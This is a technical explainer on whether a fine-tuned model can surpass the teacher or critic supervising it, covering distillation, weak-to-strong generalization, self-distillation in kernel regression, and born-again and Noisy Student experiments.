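# Can a policy surpass the critic that supervises its fine-tuning?

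## What it means for a model to surpass its critic

Fine-tuning is the further training a model gets after pretraining. In pretraining, a large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model has learned a lot but is not much use. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) points out that a pretrained model asked for the capital of France may reply with more quiz questions, because in its training text one quiz question usually follows another. Fine-tuning uses far less data to train the model to answer the question, follow instructions or get better at a particular job.

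The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. Its critic, or supervisor, is any model whose output steers the fine-tuning. Models now often fill this role because human labour is expensive. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add a reason besides cost: once a model comes near human level in some field, human feedback may carry too little information to improve it further. They also ask how a model can keep improving after it has matched its supervisors, a question that applies equally when the supervisor is a model.

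A critic can supervise a policy in several ways. It can supply the answer itself, either as a label for each training input or as a full set of probabilities over the possible answers, which the policy learns to reproduce. The critic is then called a teacher, the policy a student, and the procedure distillation. A critic can also act as a reviser, which rewrites the policy's own answer to produce the training target. Or it can comment on the answer ("the second step does not follow") and leave the policy to improve it. A critic that only scores an answer or picks the better of two is a judge, or a verifier if its only possible verdicts are "right" and "wrong", as when a program runs a test.

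A judge can recognize a good answer without being able to produce one, which a teacher would have to do. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) based a training method on this difference. People struggle to demonstrate how to control a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, but they can compare its attempts, and those comparisons were enough to train on.

### Two senses of surpassing

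A chess coach may lose every game to the pupil and still be a good coach. The coach sees that the pupil neglects endgames, sets exercises, and notices when the play improves. Here the pupil surpasses the coach in the sense of doing the task better than the coach would.

Now suppose the pupil gives up a rook for an advantage that appears only twenty moves later, and the coach marks the move as a blunder. This kind of superiority is different and more troublesome, because the pupil's answer is better than the coach can recognise. If the training relies only on the coach's marks, it will discourage the move. In chess, the result of the game at least provides another check on the pupil's play. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human supervisor could reliably tell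 whether that code is safe to run or does what the user wanted.

A model can surpass its critic in both senses at once. A student that corrects some of its teacher's labelling errors, and adds none of its own, does the task better than the teacher. It also gives answers that the teacher would mark wrong, because the teacher judges answers only by its own labels. Experimenters can measure the improvement with an answer key that they kept from both models, but someone who could check the student only against the teacher would see just that the two disagree.

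### The ceiling argument

Let J be the average quality of a model's answers over the inputs that matter, judged by the true standard of the task. If the student gives every output the same probability as the teacher does on each of those inputs, then J(student) = J(teacher). So, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) observe in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it.

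Verma writes that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. The argument is sound, but it proves only that *perfect* imitation yields equality, which is less than people tend to take from it. An imperfect imitator differs from its teacher, and the argument doesn't show that it must be worse.

The usual measure of how far a student is from matching is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is zero when two probability distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it has a direction. Write T(y) for the teacher's probability of output y and S(y) for the student's. As Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, set them out, the two directions are:

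- Forward, from teacher to student: KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(y) log [T(y) / S(y)]
- Reverse, from student to teacher: KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(y) log [S(y) / T(y)]

Each sum runs over all outputs y. The forward divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the teacher, of how much more probable the teacher makes them than the student does. It penalizes a student for assigning low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. The reverse divergence averages over the student's own outputs, so it penalizes the student for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, but penalizes omissions only slightly. Suppose a teacher assigns equal probability to two answers, and a student assigns them 0.99 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the forward divergence is about 1.61 and the reverse about 0.64. If the student gave the second answer zero probability, the forward divergence would become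 infinite, while the reverse would rise only to 0.69.

Both directions reach zero when the student copies its teacher, so distillation aims at the ceiling with either formula. Whether a real student ends up there depends on four premises: that the match is exact, that it holds on the inputs the student will face, that teacher and student have the same information, and that the critic is used as a target rather than a judge.

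Students often don't match their teachers exactly, even when they could. Stanton and colleagues distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture, so the students had the capacity to copy their teachers perfectly. With a small network and handwritten digits, teacher and student agreed on over 99% of test images, and the student was no better than its teacher. With a larger network and a harder set of photographs, they agreed far less often, and a student distilled on a small set of images was more accurate than its teacher. Distilling on more images increased agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. But when the teacher was a combination of three networks, which was better than any student trained alone, closer agreement went with slightly higher student accuracy.

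A student can also outperform its teacher partway through learning to imitate it. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on simulated household tasks, with a larger model supplying probabilities for each of the student's own steps. The student's success rate rose from 16.5% to a peak of 82.8%, compared with the teacher's 68.9%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued.

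Zhong and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a toy model in which a task requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right with probability 0.83, so it succeeds 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% of the time. The student starts at 0.99 on one decision and 0.10 on the other, for a success rate of 9.9%. Training moves both probabilities towards 0.83, but the update rate is forty times higher for the weak decision. For a while the student is therefore near 0.99 on one decision and near 0.83 on the other, and its success rate peaks at 82.0%. The higher probability then falls to 0.83 as well, and the success rate settles at 68.9%. The KL divergence falls throughout. The rates were chosen for illustration, but whatever their values, a student in this model that starts with no advantage over its teacher on either decision never overtakes it.

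In practice, a student also does not automatically surpass its teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student still scored below its 30-billion-parameter teacher after plain distillation of this kind. With a modified method, the same student averaged 76.11% over six benchmarks, compared with the teacher's 73.82%.

The premise about inputs also fails, though less obviously. Many different functions can fit the same training labels, so matching the teacher on the training inputs doesn't determine what the student does on others. Suppose a teacher labels only easy problems, which it gets right, and the student learns to match every label. If the student is then given hard problems on which the teacher would fail, how it handles them depends on how the student itself is built.

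A teacher may have information during training that the student will not have in use, such as the correct answer. The teacher's performance can then be measured with or without the answer, and a student that learns to match the teacher's performance with the answer will beat its performance without it. The student may not learn much, though. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) gave an unchanged student the full worked solution and treated its resulting accuracy as the attainable limit. It then measured how much of the gap between the student's unaided accuracy and that limit each training method closed. On 800 problems, of which the student solved 89.6% unaided, no method closed any of the gap.

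When the critic is a judge, the ceiling argument does not apply, because the critic gives no answer for the policy to match. Training makes the policy's high-scoring attempts more likely, so the policy is, in Verma's words, "bounded by what the reward can recognize as good". This bound limits surpassing the critic in the second sense but not in the first. The reward can also fail to track correctness. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

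### Where could the improvement come from?

In self-distillation, a student model trains only on the predictions of a teacher that is either the same model or another with the same architecture. The student often does better than the teacher on new data, even though the predictions contain no information about the task that the teacher lacked. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) called this a mystery in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*.

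Information theory sharpens the puzzle. Let X be the truth about the task, Z the current model, D the data it generates, and Z′ the next model, trained on D alone. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces one's uncertainty about X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply a standard theorem, the data processing inequality. The information that D and Z′ jointly carry about X splits up in two ways:

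I(X; D) + I(X; Z′ | D) = I(X; Z′) + I(X; D | Z′)

Since Z′ depends only on D and random numbers, it adds nothing about X once D is known, and the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative. Hence I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; D), and by the same reasoning I(X; D) ≤ I(X; Z). *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same bound for a loop in which the next model starts from the current one's parameters as well as its data. No such closed loop can end with more information about the task than it began with.

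A model can become more accurate without gaining information about the task, so Li and colleagues conclude too quickly that performance declines as a closed loop repeats. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers. Retraining it on its own most frequent answer would raise its accuracy on that question from 40% to 100% without adding any fact about the task. The model already had the information but was using it poorly. If the most frequent answer had been wrong, the same procedure would have reduced its accuracy to zero. Wang and colleagues accept the distinction between information and accuracy. Their bound limits the amount of information available and does not describe how a model uses it.

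The example has a generation-verification gap, which is the improvement a model can gain by using its own judgment to select among its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the performance of the model's answers after they are reweighted by a verifier's scores, minus their performance before. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler test, in which the gap is positive if the model is right more often when it chooses one answer from several than when it generates a single answer.

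With two different models the puzzle loosens, since each may know things that the other does not, and a student can end up with some of both. Zhong's household student did just that at its peak. Still, an improvement has to have a source, and there are five main candidates:

- The student's own bias towards simple solutions may smooth away errors in the labels.
- Pretraining may have given the student abilities that the supervision only has to bring out.
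- Training on many labels may average out random errors, though not systematic ones, which recur on recognisable inputs and which a student can therefore learn.
- Privileged information, such as a reference solution, may make the teacher's signals better than its unaided answers.
- An outside check, such as a program that runs the policy's code, may add facts that neither model had.

The outside check adds a term to the bound. If S is a signal from outside the loop, the bound on the next model becomes I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z), where the second term is the information S provides about the task that the model did not already contain. Privileged information works the same way, because the reference solution also comes from outside the loop. The other three candidates are limited to the information the models contain at the start, though that may be a good deal.

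### Measuring how far a student gets

Burns and colleagues devised a measure for the case in which a weak model supplies labels to a stronger one, such as a GPT-2-level supervisor and a GPT-4 student. It takes three training runs. The first trains the weak supervisor on true labels. The second trains the strong student on the supervisor's labels. The third trains the same strong model on true labels, to find out what it can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

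PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong model on true labels − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72%, and the strong model trained with true labels 80%. The gap between the supervisor and the strong model is 20 points, and the student has closed 12 of them, so the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6.

If the strong model trained on true labels beats the supervisor, a PGR above 0 means that the student has surpassed the supervisor in the first sense. In the example, the student scored 72% and the supervisor 60%. A student that copied the supervisor exactly, errors included, would have scored 60%, for a PGR of 0. A PGR below 1 means that the supervision left some of the student's capability unused. The same model reached 80% with true labels, so the supervisor's mistakes lowered the student's score by 8 points.

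PGR is a ratio, so it does not show the size of the performance gap. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 61.2% and a strong model at 62% also give a PGR of 0.6, although the student is only 1.2 percentage points better than its supervisor. The measure also needs true labels, both for the third run and for scoring all three models. Burns and colleagues use those labels in their experiment, but note that nobody will have them for tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate.

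## A model refitted to its own predictions: kernel regression

Fitting a curve to a few noisy points is one of the simplest tasks in which a student can outperform its teacher, and a reader can check most of the steps by hand. Mobahi and colleagues used this task to explain the gains from self-distillation. Their teacher is a curve fitted to the noisy labels, and their student is a second curve fitted to the teacher's predictions by the same procedure. The student has no larger model, reference answer or outside check to learn from, so any gain has to come from the fitting procedure.

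### Regression with a penalty

Suppose someone reads a poor thermometer at eleven times of day and wants a function f that gives the temperature at any time x. Many functions pass exactly through all eleven readings. Most of them swing wildly in between, and all of them reproduce the thermometer's errors. The usual remedy is regularization, which charges the fit for being rough as well as for missing the readings. With K training points x₁, …, x_K and labels y₁, …, y_K, Mobahi and colleagues look for the function that minimizes

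(1/K) Σ (f(x_k) − y_k)² + c · R(f)

The first term is the average squared distance from the labels. R(f) measures roughness, for example by adding up how sharply the curve bends, and c sets the weight on roughness. If c is close to zero, the curve runs through nearly every reading. As c grows, the curve flattens out towards zero.

The solution is a weighted sum of K functions, one for each training point. Their shape, called the kernel, depends on R. The kernel's values at the training points form a K-by-K matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of values across the points and has a positive eigenvalue d. With a penalty on roughness, a slow rise and fall over the day has a large d, while a zigzag that changes sign at every reading has a small one. Any set of labels is a weighted sum of these patterns in exactly one way.

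The patterns do not interact, so one can work out the fit for each separately. Let z be the amount of a pattern in the labels and a the amount in the fitted curve. The penalty on that amount is proportional to a²/d, which makes zigzags expensive and slow swings cheap. The best a minimizes

(a − z)² + c · a²/d

Setting the derivative to zero gives (a − z) + c · a/d = 0, and hence

a = z · d/(d + c)

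Self-distillation replaces z with a and fits again. The points, kernel and penalty don't change, so if c also stays the same, the second fit multiplies the pattern by the same factor, d/(d + c). After n fits, z · (d/(d + c))ⁿ remains. The factor is close to 1 when d is much larger than c and close to 0 when d is much smaller, so patterns with small d shrink fastest.

### A worked example

Take just two patterns, a smooth one with d = 1 and a jagged one with d = 0.1, and hold c at 0.1. Each fit multiplies the smooth pattern by 1/1.1 = 0.909 and the jagged one by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Let the truth contain one unit of the smooth pattern and none of the jagged one, and let the labels add independent noise of variance 0.25 to each. The expected squared error after n fits is then

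(1 − 0.909ⁿ)² + 0.25 · 0.909²ⁿ + 0.25 · 0.5²ⁿ

The first term is the signal that the shrinkage has removed, and the other two are the noise that remains in each pattern.

| Fit | Signal lost | Noise left, smooth | Noise left, jagged | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.207 | 0.062 | 0.277 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.171 | 0.016 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.062 | 0.141 | 0.004 | 0.207 |
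| 4 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.001 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.240 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.) The second fit was trained only on the first fit's predictions, yet its expected error is 22% lower. The error falls because the second fit does not reproduce the first exactly, a disagreement that theorists of weak-to-strong generalization call misfit. After the third fit, little jagged noise remains, and further rounds remove more signal than noise.

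The improvement depends on whether the signal is in the smooth pattern or the jagged one. If the truth were one unit of the jagged pattern and none of the smooth one, the first three fits would have errors of 0.519, 0.749 and 0.911, all worse than the raw labels. The procedure removes whatever is rough, whether signal or noise, so it helps if the truth is smooth.

### Collapse to zero

Mobahi and colleagues fix an error tolerance ε rather than c. Each round, they take the smoothest function whose average squared distance from the current labels is at most ε, so c takes whatever value just meets the tolerance. This resembles the common practice of training a network until its loss reaches a chosen level.

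This makes the later rounds more drastic. Write ‖y‖ for the length of the label vector, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared labels. Every refit shortens it, while the permitted error stays the same. For any round, c lies between

d_min √(Kε) / (‖y‖ − √(Kε)) and d_max √(Kε) / (‖y‖ − √(Kε))

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Both bounds grow without limit as ‖y‖ falls towards √(Kε). Once ‖y‖ is no larger than √(Kε), the zero function is itself within the tolerance and has no roughness at all, so it is the solution, and every later round returns zero again. With a fixed c, the fit would approach zero without ever reaching it.

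Mobahi and colleagues prove that the collapse cannot come before a certain number of rounds, namely

(‖y₀‖ / √(Kε) − 1) / κ

where y₀ is the vector of original labels and κ = d_max/d_min. If the original labels are ten times as long as √(Kε) and κ is 3, the loop is good for at least three rounds. If κ is 1,000, the formula gives less than a hundredth of a round, which guarantees nothing, though the loop may still run for several.

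Up to that point the surviving patterns become steadily more unequal. Take two patterns with eigenvalues d_k > d_j, and compare the fractions of each that are left after t fits. Theorem 5 of the same paper states that the first fraction divided by the second is at least

[(m + d_min/d_j) / (m + d_min/d_k)]ᵗ, with m = ‖y₀‖/√(Kε) − 1

The number in square brackets exceeds 1, so this bound grows exponentially with t. The curve becomes sparse in the sense that it depends on fewer and fewer patterns, although the others become negligible without reaching zero. In the worked example, the ratio is 1.8 after one fit, 6.0 after three and 19.9 after five.

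A smaller tolerance makes each round change the curve less but allows more rounds before the collapse. Mobahi and colleagues show that the net effect is a higher guaranteed sparsity. But if the tolerance is exactly zero, the first curve passes through every label, and the second fit returns the same curve. The student then matches its teacher perfectly and the ceiling argument applies in full, so further rounds improve nothing.

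### Early stopping is a different remedy

Stopping training earlier is another way to keep the first fit from following noisy labels too closely. In this setting, early stopping means a single fit with a larger ε, and so a larger c. This also shrinks the jagged pattern more than the smooth one, but the difference is limited. As c grows, the factor d/(d + c) gets close to d/c, so the ratio between two patterns' factors approaches the ratio of their eigenvalues but never exceeds it. In the example that limit is 10. Self-distillation passes it at the fourth fit, where the ratio is 10.9.

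The argument does not cover the other common form of early stopping, halting a numerical optimizer partway, because the analysis contains no optimizer. Mobahi and colleagues compared this form with self-distillation in a neural network. They recorded an image classifier's training loss at the end of each round of self-distillation, then trained fresh networks on the original labels and stopped them at the same losses. The test accuracies did not match, so the two procedures were not equivalent even when they fit the original labels equally closely.

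### From a sine wave to image classifiers

To illustrate the theory, Mobahi and colleagues sampled one period of a sine wave at 11 evenly spaced points and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the height of the wave. A curve fitted without regularization ran through all the noisy points and missed the wave badly. With a tolerance of 0.04, refitting at first brought the curve closer to the wave and then made it too flat. The solution collapsed to zero after four usable fits, including the original. The smaller coefficients shrank faster throughout, as follows from Theorem 5.

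Theorists have shown that extremely wide neural networks behave like kernel regression during training, which gives some reason to expect real networks to follow the same course. Earlier experiments, including those with "born-again" networks, stopped after one or two rounds. Mobahi and colleagues ran more than ten rounds with ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They repeated each sequence of rounds ten times from random starting weights.

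Accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round. Accuracy on new images rose and then fell, both with squared error and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. A different network, VGG-16, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100. The theorems do not strictly apply to these networks, which are not infinitely wide, but a rise followed by a fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy approaches some best value under refitting and stays there.

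One result fits the theory less well. Mobahi and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's top choice instead of its probabilities. The teacher had almost memorized its training data, so only a small share of the labels changed, yet the students still improved. The researchers suggested a connection with learning from noisy labels but did not pursue it.

### How the gain grows with label noise

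Das and Sanghavi (2023) studied that connection in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*. Their student trains on a weighted average of the teacher's prediction (weight ξ) and the original label (weight 1 − ξ), so ξ = 0 reproduces the teacher and ξ = 1 gives the pure refit. They used ridge regression, the linear version of the problem above, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. As ξ rises from 0 to 1, the error from noise falls and the error from lost signal rises, as in the table of fits.

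The best ξ rises with the noise and can exceed 1. Suppose the label is 10 and the teacher predicts 8. With ξ = 1.5, the student's target is 1.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 7, which is further from the label than the teacher's prediction. Das and Sanghavi call this anti-learning.

They tested the idea on image datasets with deliberately corrupted labels, training only a final layer on top of a frozen, pretrained network. With ξ = 1 and random corruption, the student's gain over its teacher, in percentage points of test accuracy, was as follows.

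| Labels corrupted | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

Refitting gave no gain when the labels were clean. Mobahi and colleagues did find a gain on uncorrupted CIFAR-100, perhaps because they trained all the layers of their networks, which gives a network more scope to overfit. With half the Caltech labels wrong, raising ξ to 1.5 increased the gain from 8.54 to 10.04 points.

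Mistakes in real data are rarely spread evenly over all classes, so Das and Sanghavi also confined the false labels on CIFAR-100 to groups of five similar classes. A trout could be mislabeled as a shark, for example, but not as a hamster. At 50% corruption the gain was 4.19 points, twice the gain with evenly spread errors. But the errors were still random enough for a student to average out. Half the trout kept the right label, and each of the four wrong labels applied to only an eighth of them. No wrong label was more common than the right one in any of the experiments, so the larger gain doesn't show that a student can correct systematic errors.

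Das and Sanghavi proved a stronger result for a classifier with two classes. In one of their cases, when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are flipped, the teacher is wrong on exactly the flipped examples but the student is always right. At 40%, for example, the teacher scores 60% and the student 100%. The teacher follows each flipped label, but with less confidence than it has in the correct ones, because the other examples of the class shift its prediction toward the correct label. When the student trains on these softened predictions, the same effect moves its own predictions for the flipped examples past 50%, to the correct label. With fewer flips the teacher is already perfect, and with more the student fails too. The proof assumes unlimited data and two classes whose features have nothing in common, which makes the task far easier than most.

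### Would a well-tuned single fit do as well?

In the worked example, refitting helped mostly because the first fit was badly tuned. A single fit with c = 0.325 instead of 0.1 has an expected error of 0.216, the same as the second fit. The third fit reached 0.207, so tuning alone would have delivered more than four-fifths of its improvement over the first fit.

The remainder comes from the shape of the shrinkage, which a different kernel could reproduce but no choice of c can. Mobahi and colleagues prove that any number of refits gives the same curve as one ordinary fit with suitably altered eigenvalues. For example, three fits at c = 0.1 with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 give the same curve as one fit at c = 0.1 with eigenvalues 0.302 and 0.014. The sceptic is therefore right in principle that some single fit does as well, but refitting produces the sharper penalty without anyone having to design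 it.

The most general answer so far is from Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*. They allow the weight ξ to take any value, including negative ones, and start from an identity that is easy to verify here. Write s for the factor d/(d + c). A refit changes it from s to s², and

s − s² = c · d/(d + c)²

The right-hand side is −c times the derivative of s with respect to c, so a refit moves the curve in the same direction as a slightly larger c would. This helps when the teacher is under-regularized, so the best ξ is then positive, whereas an over-regularized teacher calls for a negative ξ, which moves the curve in the opposite direction.

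In the worked example at c = 0.1, a single mixed refit with the best weight, about 1.76, has an error of 0.203, which is lower than the error after three pure refits. At c = 0.4, the teacher already smooths too much, so a pure refit raises the error from 0.219 to 0.305, while a mixed refit with a weight of −0.24 lowers it to 0.216.

Dang and colleagues prove that the best mixture beats the teacher at every penalty where the teacher's error rises or falls as the penalty changes. This holds for any squared prediction error, however the data arose. The best mixture can perform well even when the penalty is a very poor choice. In one idealized case with almost no regularization, it came within 0.01% of the lowest possible error.

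At the teacher's best penalty, however, the error curve is flat and the student and teacher tie. To beat the best single fit, the student has to start from a different penalty. In the worked example, c = 0.061 with ξ = 2.65 gives the student an error of 0.200, compared with 0.216 for the best single fit. Dang and colleagues found such a gain on two of four real datasets, blog posts and air-quality readings, but not on crime statistics or image features from CIFAR-10.

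The outcome depends on how the signal is distributed across patterns with different eigenvalues. Das and Sanghavi show that optimal self-distillation beats optimal regularization when there is more signal in the patterns with larger eigenvalues, and construct cases in which it never does, at any noise level. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) studies two extremes for linear regression when each round mixes the original labels back in with its own tuned weight. Repeated self-distillation doesn't improve on a well-tuned single fit, however many rounds are used, if all the eigenvalues are equal or the true coefficients are spread equally over all the patterns. If the eigenvalues all differ and the signal lies in a single pattern, it can cut the error by a factor close to the number of patterns.

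The advantage that Pareek and colleagues prove over a single round of self-distillation also grows in proportion to the number of patterns, but with a constant of about 1/500, so their theorem establishes an advantage only when there are more than 500 patterns. In practice, a second round can help with far fewer. On an air-quality dataset, they measured a test error of 2.01 for the best single fit, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two, a reduction of 47%. The two weights were −0.9 and −16.2, far outside the usual range of 0 to 1. On a dataset of household energy use, neither one round nor two reduced the error.

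Repeated refitting does no harm here because the weights are tuned. If another round would only hurt, the tuning can set the weights to reproduce the previous result. The pure refits of Mobahi and colleagues lack this option, and they eventually ruin the curve.

Choosing a good weight requires information about the truth. Pareek and colleagues used separate validation data with real labels, and Dang and colleagues devised a formula that estimates the best ξ from the original training labels, without a validation set. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) examines a harder case, in which the teacher labels fresh inputs and the student has no true labels from either source. According to the paper, mixing the two models' predictions with the best weight improves on the teacher for almost every pair of penalties, but the teacher's outputs and the fresh inputs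 are not enough to determine that weight. Having the teacher label more inputs is not enough either, since at a fixed penalty the student's error can rise as the number of inputs grows.

### The ceiling on refitting

Refitting can remove noise from the labels but cannot add signal they lack. Every method in this family multiplies each pattern in the labels by some number. A negative ξ can raise that number where the teacher shrank a pattern too much, but a pattern absent from the labels stays at zero whatever the multiplier. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, the labels contain no information about the coefficient in that direction, and Das and Sanghavi note that no algorithm can recover it.

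Refitting does not remove all the noise. Suppose a pattern contains an amount θ of signal and noise of variance v. The multiplier with the smallest expected error is θ²/(θ² + v), which leaves an error of θ²v/(θ² + v). Pareek and colleagues prove that repeated self-distillation cannot bring the total expected error below the sum of these errors over all patterns, and that it can reach this minimum in as many rounds as there are patterns if all the eigenvalues differ. In the worked example, the best multipliers are 0.8 and 0, and the minimum is 0.20. The third pure refit had already reached 0.207.

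A systematic error is worse than leftover noise because it can look just like signal. Suppose the thermometer also reads too high in the afternoon, by an amount that rises and falls slowly over the day, adding half a unit to the smooth pattern. The labels then contain 1.5 units on average where the truth is 1. Each refit shrinks the error by the same 9% as the signal, so after three fits the curve still contains 1.13 units on average, a third of which comes from the thermometer's error. Validation readings from the same thermometer would also be too high in the afternoon, so revealing the problem would take a better thermometer.

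## Students that outdo the teachers or players they imitate

Mobahi and colleagues set out to explain a two-year-old result. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) had trained image classifiers to imitate others of identical design, and most of the imitators were more accurate than the classifiers they imitated. Until then, people had mainly used distillation to compress a large model, or several combined, into a small one, and were satisfied if the small one lost little accuracy.

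### Born-again networks

Each student started from different random weights and learned to reproduce its teacher's probabilities on the teacher's training images. The gains were clearest on CIFAR-100 with a family of networks called DenseNets. The table gives their test errors in percent.

| Parameters | Teacher | Student, teacher's outputs only | Student, outputs and true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
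| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 |

The smallest student nearly matched the largest teacher, which was eight times its size. The results were mixed on CIFAR-10, an easier task, where students of the three most accurate of eight teachers did slightly worse than their teachers.

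True labels did not help the CIFAR-100 students, probably because the teachers had fitted almost every training image, so their outputs already contained the labels. But with language models, the method worked only if the student also trained on the true next words. Furlanello and colleagues suggest this was because those teachers were far from fitting their training text.

Further generations brought uneven gains. In one chain, the teacher's error was 17.16%, and the errors of successive students were 16.26%, 16.30% and 15.5%. In another chain, the third student was worse than the second.

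The teacher could also be much weaker than the student. A DenseNet that learned from a small network with 30.05% error reached 24.93% error, while the same DenseNet trained on true labels reached 17.69%. That is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.41. When the teacher's error was 19.08%, the DenseNet reached 16.79%, which is lower than its error when trained on true labels.

### Noisy Student

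Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, gave the student a larger network and more images than its teacher had. The first teacher had 66 million parameters and was 85.0% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It labelled photographs from a pool of 300 million, of which the researchers kept 81 million after filtering. A student with 480 million parameters trained on these and the original labelled images, and reached 87.6%. That student taught a second of the same size (88.1%), which taught a third (88.4%). The third also trained on twice as many unlabelled images per labelled one as the second had, so its gain did not come only from a better teacher.

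Only 0.5 points of the 3.4-point gain came from the large network's extra parameters, since that network scored 85.5% when it trained on the labelled images alone. Students no larger than their teachers still gained about 0.8 points in a single round.

The noise mattered more. The teacher labelled a clean photograph, but the student had to give the same answer for a distorted version, with parts of its own network switched off at random. In a test with a medium-sized network as both teacher and student, Xie and colleagues also trained a student without this noise on the unlabelled images. With 130 million unlabelled images, the teacher scored 84.0%, the noised student 85.1% and the student without noise 84.3%. With only 1.3 million, the scores were 83.3%, 83.9% and 83.2%, so the student without noise did not improve on its teacher.

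Distorting the images also adds the outside knowledge that a tilted photograph of a swing still shows a swing. The teacher had trained on distorted images too, but only labelled ones.

| What the student had | Born-again image classifier | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | None in the best runs | The teacher's |
| Extra images | None | 81 million, unlabelled |
| Noise | No more than the teacher | Distortions and switched-off parts, now on the unlabelled images too |
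| Greater size | No | In the first round only |

### Why the students improved

The born-again networks are harder to explain, because they had so few advantages over their teachers. One possible explanation is that they learned from the information in the teacher's probabilities for wrong classes, often called dark knowledge. For a picture labeled "trout", these probabilities may also show that the picture looks a little like a shark and not at all like a hamster.

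Furlanello and colleagues tested this by keeping the teacher's top probability and randomly shuffling the others among the remaining classes. The average gain across the four DenseNets fell from 0.99 to 0.38 points, so the similarities between classes account for much of the improvement but not all of it. The shuffled outputs still contain information about the teacher's confidence in each image. But when the researchers trained on the true labels and used the teacher's confidence only to give low-confidence images less weight, the average gain was 0.11 points, and the largest network got worse.

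Dark knowledge cannot fully explain why the student does better than the teacher, since the teacher has it too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, propose that the student adds something from its own random initialization. Their theory concerns "multi-view" data, in which any of several features can identify an object, such as a car's wheels or headlights.

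Suppose 80% of car pictures show both wheels and headlights, 10% show only wheels, and 10% show only headlights. A network quickly learns one feature, say wheels, and can then classify 90% of its training pictures. Those pictures no longer contribute much to its training, and the remaining 10% are too few to teach it about headlights, so it memorizes them from accidental details. It ends up classifying all of its training pictures correctly, but only 90% of new ones. Another network that starts from different random weights may learn headlights instead, and an average of several networks will usually cover both features.

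A student can learn its teacher's feature from dark knowledge, the small scores the teacher gives to wrong classes. If a cat's eyes look faintly like headlights, a teacher that recognizes headlights gives the picture a small score for "car", and a student has to learn headlights too to reproduce that score. In self-distillation, the student's own initialization may also lead it to learn wheels, so it ends up with both features. Half the time its initialization leads it to the same feature as its teacher and it gains nothing, so its average error should fall from 10% to about 5%. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a similar result for a two-layer network. A single network has an error of about 0.5μ, where μ depends on the data, and a self-distilled one has at most 0.26μ. An average of enough networks, or a student distilled from that average, has at most 0.01μ.

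In experiments with a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, single networks averaged 71.7%, a self-distilled network scored 73.1%, and averaging the outputs of ten networks gave 76.9%. Combining distilled students added only about 2 points, compared with about 5 for ordinary networks, as expected if the students had already absorbed most of the features. Averaging did not generally help on artificial data without multiple views.

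The evidence here is weaker for the view that self-distillation acts as regularization. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried self-distillation on kernel versions of neural networks, where one might expect smoothing to work best, and the student scored lower than the best of ten single models in 10 of 13 comparisons. However, the best of ten is a hard standard to meet.

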